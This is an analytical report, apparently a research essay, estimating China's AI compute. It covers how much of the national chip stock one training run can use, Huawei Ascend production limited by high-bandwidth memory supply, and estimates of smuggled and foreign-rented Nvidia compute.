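No public source gives a failure rate for China's chips, but even a high one would matter less than the growth of frontier training compute. If China neither added nor lost chips after the start of 2026 and frontier training compute grew fourfold a year, the ratio of China's stock to frontier training compute would fall to 1/1,024 of its starting value by the end of 2030. If a tenth of the chips also failed each year, 59% would remain after five years, and the ratio would fall to about 1/1,700. On the slowest of the three growth paths, 2.5-fold a year, the ratio would fall to 1/98 without chip failures and 1/165 with them.

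Replacing losses of 10% would take about 180,000 H100e in the first year, or some 234,000 Ascend 910Cs, merely to keep the stock constant.

### From a national total to a single run

A training run can't draw on every chip in a country. In each step, the chips work on different data or different parts of the model, then exchange results before the next step begins, so a slow link or a failed chip can hold up thousands of other chips. Developers therefore want large numbers of identical chips, close together and free of other work for months.

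Huawei's campus at Horinger shows how much compute China has managed to concentrate at one site so far. Using satellite images, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had 19,000 H100e at the start of 2026 and has had 81,000 since August, all of it Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest American site, had 278,000 H100e in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and 1,475,000 by the end of November, according to Epoch AI's overview of data centres. Horinger therefore fell from 7% of Colossus 2's size to 5.5%, even though it grew more than fourfold during the year.

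The gap between these sites will probably widen. A new building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e in late December, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the compute at the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. Horinger also needs more power for its compute, with 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, compared with about 0.85 kilowatts at Colossus 2 in the summer of 2026.

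At the start of 2026, Horinger had 19,000 H100e, about 1% of the compute inside China. Compute in the United States is also spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there. That share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is about 14 million, of which Colossus 2 held only 2%. American developers can build far larger clusters mainly because their country has so much more compute in total.

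Elsewhere in China, the chips are spread over many small sites. Guizhou province had more than 150 exaFLOPS in 2025 and 50 data centres built or under construction, according to China Daily (2026). On the 16-bit reading, that averages about 3,000 H100e per data centre. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 exaFLOPS of intelligent computing across 284 data centres, or about 230 H100e each. Some of these sites probably have no AI chips, so the others average more, but few can be large.

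The government is trying to connect the sites. Eight regional hubs contain more than 80% of the official total, and a national platform for monitoring and dispatch reaches 72% of it, according to CGTN. Such a platform can send a job to a data centre with free chips, which helps with inference and small experiments, but it does not give distant chips the fast links that a single large training run requires.

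Mixed hardware also makes it harder to concentrate compute in one training run. About ten Chinese firms besides Huawei make AI chips, which have their own software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. These firms' chips total about 200,000 H100e, and the H20s, which are better suited to inference, add another 224,000. A developer training a large model can still use both groups for inference and experiments, freeing better chips for the main run.

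Many of the better chips are also busy. The Fujian provincial government reports that daily token use in China rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion in March 2026. By ChinaTalk's demand-side figures, installed inference chips provide more than three times as much compute as training chips, measured in H100e. The training chips are also divided among many competing firms. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that this makes it hard for a Chinese company to make up for weaker chips, since it would have to gather a larger share of its country's compute than any American lab.

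### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei's chips make up more than a third of the compute inside China, so the country's training capacity depends heavily on how well they work for training. Their software is a known weakness. Huawei introduced its programming system, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to adapt their training code. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

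The best-known failure to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is DeepSeek's. After the company released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia chips to Ascend. It tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and the release was delayed, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Complaints about Ascend chips at the time included instability, slower links between chips, and software inferior to Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

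Even when a run succeeds, an Ascend delivers less than its rated speed suggests. In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300 has eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend 910C. If a GB300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, a 910C does the work of 0.25 to 0.31, compared with its rated value of 0.77. Blablová and Rahman note that DeepSeek's own tests put the 910C at about 60% of an H100, while *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* calls it slightly worse than an H20 for training, which would mean less than 0.15. Cunningham's range is the most useful because it allows for failures and communication delays across a large cluster.

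DeepSeek's failure is now more than a year old, and Chinese companies have since done better. The most important case is Meituan, a delivery company, which says that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and its training data came to more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token, training took

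6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan doesn't name the chip but says each has less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes. That excludes the 910C and the 950 series, and Cunningham concludes that the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, allowing for time lost to failures and assuming 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier state of the model. The company has not published the actual duration or failure rate, but its account is technically consistent.

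LongCat shows that a Chinese company can keep tens of thousands of domestic chips working on one model. It is weaker evidence about larger runs. If the chips were 910Bs, the cluster was equal to about 17,000 H100e, and the run used a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

Other reports of training on Ascends concern post-training, the later and less demanding stages. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, updating all its parameters. Feng (2026), reporting on the same work in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, still describes Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, appear to keep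 Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

Public records may not show every lab that trains on Huawei's Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that documents training on them, but at least 40% of top models come with no information about their hardware.

### Larger clusters and linked sites

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work as one machine. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the system reaches 300 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, about the same as 300 H100s. Huawei has announced the Atlas 950 SuperCluster for the end of 2026, with up to 524 exaFLOPS, according to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*. If that is an 8-bit figure, a full cluster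 would have about 265,000 H100e, more than three times Horinger's present size. But that is the product's maximum size, and it does not show whether a customer can obtain enough chips to fill one.

DeepSeek's plans are more concrete. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who say the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building there. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that a 950DT is worth about half an H100e, so DeepSeek's cluster would have nearly 80,000 H100e. It would be more than four times the size of Meituan's, and one developer would control it.

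Training across several sites could raise the limit further. Google already connects campuses in Nebraska, Iowa and Ohio for this purpose, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. In China, a research network that opened in December 2025 links 40 cities over some 2,000 kilometres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* claims that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, but a post by a data-centre services company is weak evidence for such a strong result.

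When distant data centres train one model together, the volume of data they exchange is a bigger problem than the distance between them. A signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in about 10 milliseconds, while one training step for a large model can take several seconds. At 16 bits each, updates for 1.6 trillion parameters fill 3.2 terabytes, which would take about 26 seconds to send over a link of one terabit per second. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but this could make the model worse.

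Latency would rule out large-scale training on rented chips only if the run were divided between China and another country, although ChinaTalk suggests that it rules out such training in general. When all the chips for a run are in one building in Malaysia, they exchange updates there, and the developer in China only has to send data and receive the trained model. Rented clusters of recent Nvidia chips may therefore be some of the best training hardware available to Chinese companies, for as long as they can rent them.

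### The usable share

A reasonable estimate is that one training run could use 1 to 10% of the chips inside China, or 18,000 to 180,000 H100e at the start of 2026.

The lower end is based on what Chinese companies have built. Meituan's cluster and Horinger at the start of 2026 each came to about 1% of the stock.

At the upper end, ChinaTalk estimates that all the chips in China dedicated to training total 128,000 H100e, or 7% of the stock. A run that used more would have to stop every other developer's training and also take chips from inference, which only the government could arrange. The largest group of identical chips it could draw on is the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which make up 27% of the compute inside China. Using two fifths of them in one run would bring the share to about 11%, but they are spread across many data centres, and nobody has publicly shown training at that scale across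 Chinese sites. A usable share far above 10% would therefore require both an unusual political decision and an unproven method of training across sites.

A sensible central value within the range is 3%, or about 55,000 H100e. That is three times as large as Meituan's cluster and somewhat smaller than the one DeepSeek is planning, which will draw on a larger national stock. These figures are based on rated speeds. On Cunningham's figures, 55,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs would do the training work of only 18,000 to 22,000 H100s, and the full 180,000 H100e would do the work of about 60,000 to 70,000.

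## Chips made in China and the parts stockpiled from abroad

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, according to a model that Epoch AI published in September. That is almost half as much compute as was located in China at the start of the year. But most of these chips use either foreign memory that is running out or a slower substitute. Chinese factories produce enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about one chip in six, and the growth of Chinese chip output to 2030 depends mainly on how quickly they can make more HBM.

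### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a die on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does this for Huawei. Some copies have defects, and engineers call the share that works the yield. Meanwhile a memory maker, such as China's CXMT, prints memory dies and stacks eight or more of them to form one unit of HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a common base and wires them together. Every step loses some parts, and the scarcest input sets the number of finished chips:

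finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. With 2 million dies, 2 million stacks and no packaging losses, Huawei could make 250,000 chips and would have 1.5 million dies left over.

Large dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if SMIC achieves a 70% yield on a smartphone die of 137 square millimetres, the same density of defects implies only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres. At that density, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure roughly 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies of the newer Ascend 950. More small dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would supply about 14 good dies for the 910C or 50 for the 950. These yields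 are illustrative, but they suggest why Huawei accepted a slower chip in the 950, which provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.77 for the 910C.

On these assumptions, SMIC has far more capacity than Huawei needs. The 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 4,500 wafers a month, even if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month on its most advanced production lines in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. It concludes that less than 10% of this capacity is enough for more than a million Ascend dies a year, and that all of it would yield tens of millions. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory.

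SMIC's production has weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the Ascend 950's lower speed may be a sign of trouble at SMIC. It also suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all the dies for earlier Ascends. If it did, SMIC has less experience with large AI chips than Huawei's past output implies.

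Still, buyers' behaviour suggests that memory is the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis pointed out that in 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. In October 2026, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese chip designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarizes that report and adds that Huawei and three competitors raised their chip prices by 20 to 50% in September as memory costs rose.

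### The stockpile

Huawei has so far avoided this limit by using foreign parts. The 2.9 million dies it obtained from TSMC were enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, and in September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected them to run out within nine months. Running out will matter little if SMIC can make enough dies to replace them.

The foreign memory is harder to replace. Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of the 11.4 million it sent in total, according to SemiAnalysis. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to about 13 million.

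Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging. Since late 2024, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and packaging losses raise the total used to 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same packaging losses.

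Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, because Huawei probably used some smuggled memory in 2025, which saved part of its stockpile. That gives 430,000 910Cs for 2026, which uses up the stockpile. In total, 13 million memory stacks are enough for about 1.3 million working 910Cs, or 1 million H100e. China already has most of that compute.

### What Huawei makes in 2026

Adding the other sources of memory gives Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The H100e values below follow from each chip's rated speed.

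| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only about 14% of the compute Huawei will make this year. The figure of 240,000 chips is close to SemiAnalysis's prediction a year earlier that Chinese HBM would suffice for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. SemiAnalysis also predicted that Huawei would fall short of a million chips without more foreign HBM, because it considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei found a use for slower memory in the 950PR, which now makes up half of the chips in the estimate.

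The 950PR is useful despite its slow memory because inference has two stages with different needs. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes a user's whole prompt at once. This requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte read, so slow memory does less harm. Memory speed matters mainly in the second stage, decoding, when the chip generates the answer. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C, while the 950DT, which has the same processor dies, reads 4 terabytes a second. Huawei can therefore reserve its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

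Sources disagree about what type of memory the 950PR uses. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's own memory for the 950 series as HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's version is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because in an alleged photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The chip was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

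The total of 1.5 million chips matches the Wall Street Journal's report of Huawei's expected shipments. Huawei's revenue forecast implies slightly fewer. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, when it made about 800,000 chips. At the same average price, $12 billion would mean sales of about 1.3 million chips. But the average price could well have fallen, because half of this year's chips have cheaper memory.

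Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The gap in computing power is larger. Nvidia's chips will be equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei's will provide under 4% as much computing power, rising to only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

### Chinese memory to 2028

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's production.

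| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM per month, at year's end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |

A smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others need HBM for their own chips.

Epoch AI finds that two timing assumptions together cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The first is that CXMT, which started 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, reaches 30,000 a month only at the end of 2026. The second is that an Ascend chip is finished five months after its memory wafers start production, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started from August 2025 to July 2026. If capacity rises evenly through the year, that is at most 110,000 wafers, compared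 with 360,000 for a full year at the final rate.

With these inputs, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would keep growing into 2029 even if CXMT stopped expanding, because that year's chips would use about 60% more memory wafers than 2028's.

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of almost 200-fold. By 2028, the memory factor falls to 11, but the computing power factor rises to about 9, which leaves a gap of 100-fold. More memory would do less to help Huawei by then, because its chips would provide so much less computing power per gigabyte than Nvidia's.

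Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, which mainly helps inference. Its chips with Chinese HBM provide as much bandwidth as 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. The 2028 figure is 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

The latest evidence on memory is mixed. CXMT plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced type, by the end of 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company had begun making it in small quantities. But only 20 to 30% of the output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader, and in tests the memory performed more like the older HBM3, according to Popa. HBM is difficult to make partly because a single bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of eight layers had a 90% chance of working, only 43% of stacks would work. Matching SK Hynix's yield would give CXMT about 2.8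 times as much usable HBM3E from the same number of wafers.

### The optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI extends the estimate to 2030 with a much rougher calculation. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies together process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Under these assumptions, they would process 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

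Growth in HBM capacity explains only part of this increase, because that capacity would rise about 5.5-fold from the end of 2028 while Huawei's output would rise 12- to 18-fold. Most of the rest comes from Epoch AI's assumptions about the Ascend 980, a chip due in 2029 for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes it will have 384 gigabytes of memory and eight times the 950's 4-bit speed. If its 8-bit speed also rises eightfold, the chip would need about 96 gigabytes per H100e, compared with the roughly 270 implied by Epoch AI's figures for 2028. Each gigabyte would then support nearly three times as much compute.

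Huawei could also design such a chip sooner. If its 2028 chips needed only 96 gigabytes per H100e, the same memory supply would support nearly 3 million H100e that year instead of 1 million. But these chips would need more processor silicon per gigabyte, so SMIC's production might become the limit instead of memory.

The wafer supply in this case is above most forecasts. Changing only the number of wafers gives the following results for 2030:

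| Memory build-out | HBM wafers a month, end of 2030 | Huawei output, H100e | Yearly growth from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT expands tenfold from 2026, with nothing from others | 300,000 | 6–9 million | 2.4–3.0× |
| China reaches 1.4 million memory wafers, 30% for HBM | 420,000 | 8–13 million | 2.9–3.5× |
| Epoch AI's optimistic case | 600,000 | 12–18 million | 3.5–4.2× |

Epoch AI calls a tenfold expansion at CXMT reasonable and cites an outside estimate for the total of 1.4 million wafers. The optimistic case is therefore demanding, but forecasts for CXMT have been rising. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the company to process 490,000 memory wafers a month in 2030. The newer figures in Epoch AI's model imply 500,000 a month by 2028.

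Even if Huawei made 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, that would be 12 to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. In the same model, Nvidia's output grows about 2.1-fold a year between 2026 and 2028. If that growth continued to 2030, Nvidia would make more than 400 million H100e that year, and Huawei's output would be 3 to 4% of Nvidia's, about the same as in 2026.

### Why the base year matters

The same estimates can make Chinese production look stagnant or extremely fast-growing, depending on the starting point.

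| Start | End | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory: 0.88 million H100e | 2028, Chinese HBM only: 1 million | 1.07× |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only: 0.12 million | 2028, Chinese HBM only: 1 million | 2.9× |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only: 1 million | 2030, optimistic: 12–18 million | 3.5–4.2× |
| 2026, all memory: 0.88 million | 2030, optimistic: 12–18 million | 1.9–2.1× |

From 2026, Huawei's total output only doubles each year, even with the optimistic build-out of memory. Growth measured from 2028 can appear to match that of frontier training compute, because the later start leaves out two years in which Chinese HBM only replaces lost supply from the stockpile and other sources.

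For China's total compute, the comparison from 2026 is more relevant, since a chip with stockpiled memory computes as well as any other. But 1 million H100e is too low as a central estimate for 2028, because it leaves out chips with slower Chinese memory, which Huawei already uses on a large scale. Another 750,000 950PR-type chips would bring the total to about 1.4 million H100e. If those chips were twice as fast, as Huawei promises for the next generation, the total would be nearly 1.8 million. Across these two cases, Huawei's output would grow 1.25- to 1.4-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, still far below the four- to fivefold annual growth of frontier training compute.

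Because this flow is small, even rapid growth after 2028 would take time to have much effect on China's stock.

### Rival forecasts and other sources

CFR's December 2025 forecast uses assumed chip numbers and does not model memory supply. In its median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. At the chips' rated speeds, that is about 0.3 million, 0.6 million and 1 million H100e. The aggressive case is twice as high in every year. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 lies between the two cases.

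CFR's median case was too low from the start. It used 400,000 chips for 2025 because that was the top of the range CFR had found in public estimates. The market research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips shipped that year, almost exactly CFR's aggressive assumption, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展* (Tencent Technology, 2026). Part of the error may come from confusing 2025 with 2026. CFR cited SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but in its September 2025 report SemiAnalysis gave 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026.

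Despite these differences, CFR also finds that Huawei falls behind. In its median case, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's drops from under 3% in 2026 to 1% in 2027. CFR calculates that even a hundredfold increase in the number of Huawei's chips by 2027 would give Huawei less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

**Other Chinese chipmakers.** Forecasts for Huawei alone understate China's output. IDC counted about 1.65 million chips from all Chinese companies in 2025, twice as many as from Huawei, according to Tencent Technology. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each. Most of the other companies' chips are much weaker than Huawei's. CFR puts Cambricon's Siyuan 590, for example, at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which makes it equal to about a quarter of an H100e.

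Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese AI compute production, which implies that all Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Huawei's share could fall. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to take 23% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 20% in 2025. TrendForce expects the share of other domestic suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to rise from 46% to 56%, and that of foreign suppliers to fall from 34% to 21%.

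But adding chip designers does not add memory. In the model for 2028, about a third of Chinese HBM goes to Huawei's competitors. If they got as much computation from each gigabyte as Huawei, the national total from Chinese HBM would be about 1.5 million H100e. If Huawei lost more of its share, much of the change would be memory moving from one Chinese company to another.

More smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise China's total AI compute. Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output rises to about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at a conservative price of $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible.

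The amount of HBM smuggled into China is very uncertain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China, and calls the result speculative. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that this route had closed, though not that all smuggling had ended. Chinese firms still seek HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Popa. Smuggling at the scale estimated for 2026, enough for 80,000 chips, would hardly change the forecast for 2028. Smuggling as much HBM as the whole domestic supply would roughly double the output that HBM allows Huawei.

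### Huawei's faster roadmap

Huawei announced on 17 September 2026 that it would release its next chips early. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The original roadmap had a single Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter, so the 960DT comes three quarters sooner, according to *ascend 910*, a reference page on the series. The 970 and 980 are still due in 2028 and 2029. Huawei says computing power will keep doubling with each generation (Dong, 2026, *华为全联接大会*).

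Launching the 960 earlier raises the limit on output only if it gets more computation from each gigabyte of memory than the 950 does. If the 960 has twice the speed and twice the memory of the 950, a given supply of HBM is enough for half as many chips, which provide the same total H100e.

Huawei's new roadmap targets a sevenfold improvement in speed over two generations, compared with the fourfold improvement implied by the original plan (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). But much of this comes from arithmetic on lower-precision numbers, and any gain limited to 4-bit numbers leaves a chip's H100e value unchanged. Somala and Bye, writing a week after the announcement, still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia to 2030, in both chip performance and total compute produced.

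A launch date is also weak evidence of production volume. Dong reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" (large groups of closely linked processors) built from Ascend 950 chips. The version Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, and a thousand of those would contain more 950s than Epoch AI estimates were produced over most of the year. Tencent Technology, reporting the same speech, applies the total to Ascend supernodes in general, so the total probably includes the older systems with 384 chips.

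DeepSeek's order is better evidence of how many chips Huawei can deliver. DeepSeek plans to buy 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026 but only about 9% of Huawei's total compute output. According to a Bloomberg report translated in Сизов (2026), *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a memory shortage will limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands this year, and Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order. Both details fit Epoch AI's estimate. If Huawei could make millions of these chips, a favoured customer would not have to wait so long for 160,000.

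DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them, TechNode reports. The data centre, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Its planned capacity is about one gigawatt. If the site is as power-efficient as Huawei's existing Horinger campus, that is enough for about 480,000 H100e, or about 950,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which is three times as many as Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

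### New lithography and stacked logic

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is one of two technical advances that could eventually make Huawei's chips much faster. It prints finer patterns than the older machines SMIC has to use. SMIC can approach the same detail by exposing a layer several times, but this slows production and adds errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI, which expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

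China is developing its own EUV machines, but Epoch AI thinks they probably won't be ready until after 2030. Even if they were ready somewhat earlier, they would add little compute by 2030. SMIC would first have to install them and achieve good yields, and it already needs eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged chip.

Huawei plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with small smartphone chips in 2026, and the first AI chip to use the technique, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030. Much of the equipment for joining the dies is outside US export controls, and China has long experience in chip packaging. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such equipment, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

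Stacking two dies lowers yield because both have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's smartphone example, about half of two-die stacks would work, before counting any failures in joining them. With dies of 800 square millimetres, only 1–2% would work. Large AI chips also produce far more heat than smartphone chips, and heat is harder to remove from a stack.

LogicFolding would let Huawei get more computation from each gigabyte of memory, which matters more as Chinese HBM production grows. But a chip that first appears in 2030 can contribute only a small part of that year's output. Huawei's larger goal is to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman generation in 2028, reportedly with stacked dies made on a 1.6-nanometre process.

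## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100e of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies were renting about another million in foreign data centres. Neither source depends on Chinese memory production, so both can grow while Huawei's output stalls. The United States can take away the rented chips far more easily, because they help Chinese developers only while their owners can lawfully serve Chinese customers. Smuggled chips keep working in China until they fail, regardless of US policy.

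### Two estimates of the same smuggling

The figure of 660,000 comes from Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers divert chips from legitimate supply chains and then sell them to users in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence on diverted shipments and once from evidence on the Chinese resale market.

US indictments and press investigations describe cases of diverted shipments from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that compute.

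The larger one concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI estimates that these servers hold about 141,000 H100e. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, but they also allege that most of the front company's orders in the scheme went there. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as smuggled to China.

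Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the inventory at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are mostly Blackwell chips and would equal about 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Press reports are weaker evidence than an indictment, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

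Most smuggling probably never comes to light, and the estimate has to allow for that:

smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of diversions detected

The last term widens the range the most. The known cases come to about 153,000 H100e if China received three quarters of the alleged Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's missing compute and all the compute in the smaller cases, and if the reporting is 80% accurate, which is Epoch AI's median. The total also depends on how many cases went unnoticed.

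| Share of diversions detected | Smuggled compute through 2025, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diverted shipments has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone can produce almost that whole range. Epoch AI's median detection rate of about 25% draws on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect a third. Epoch AI expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace that person's earlier shipments. But nobody has measured the rate for chips, and one large case can change an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became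 public.

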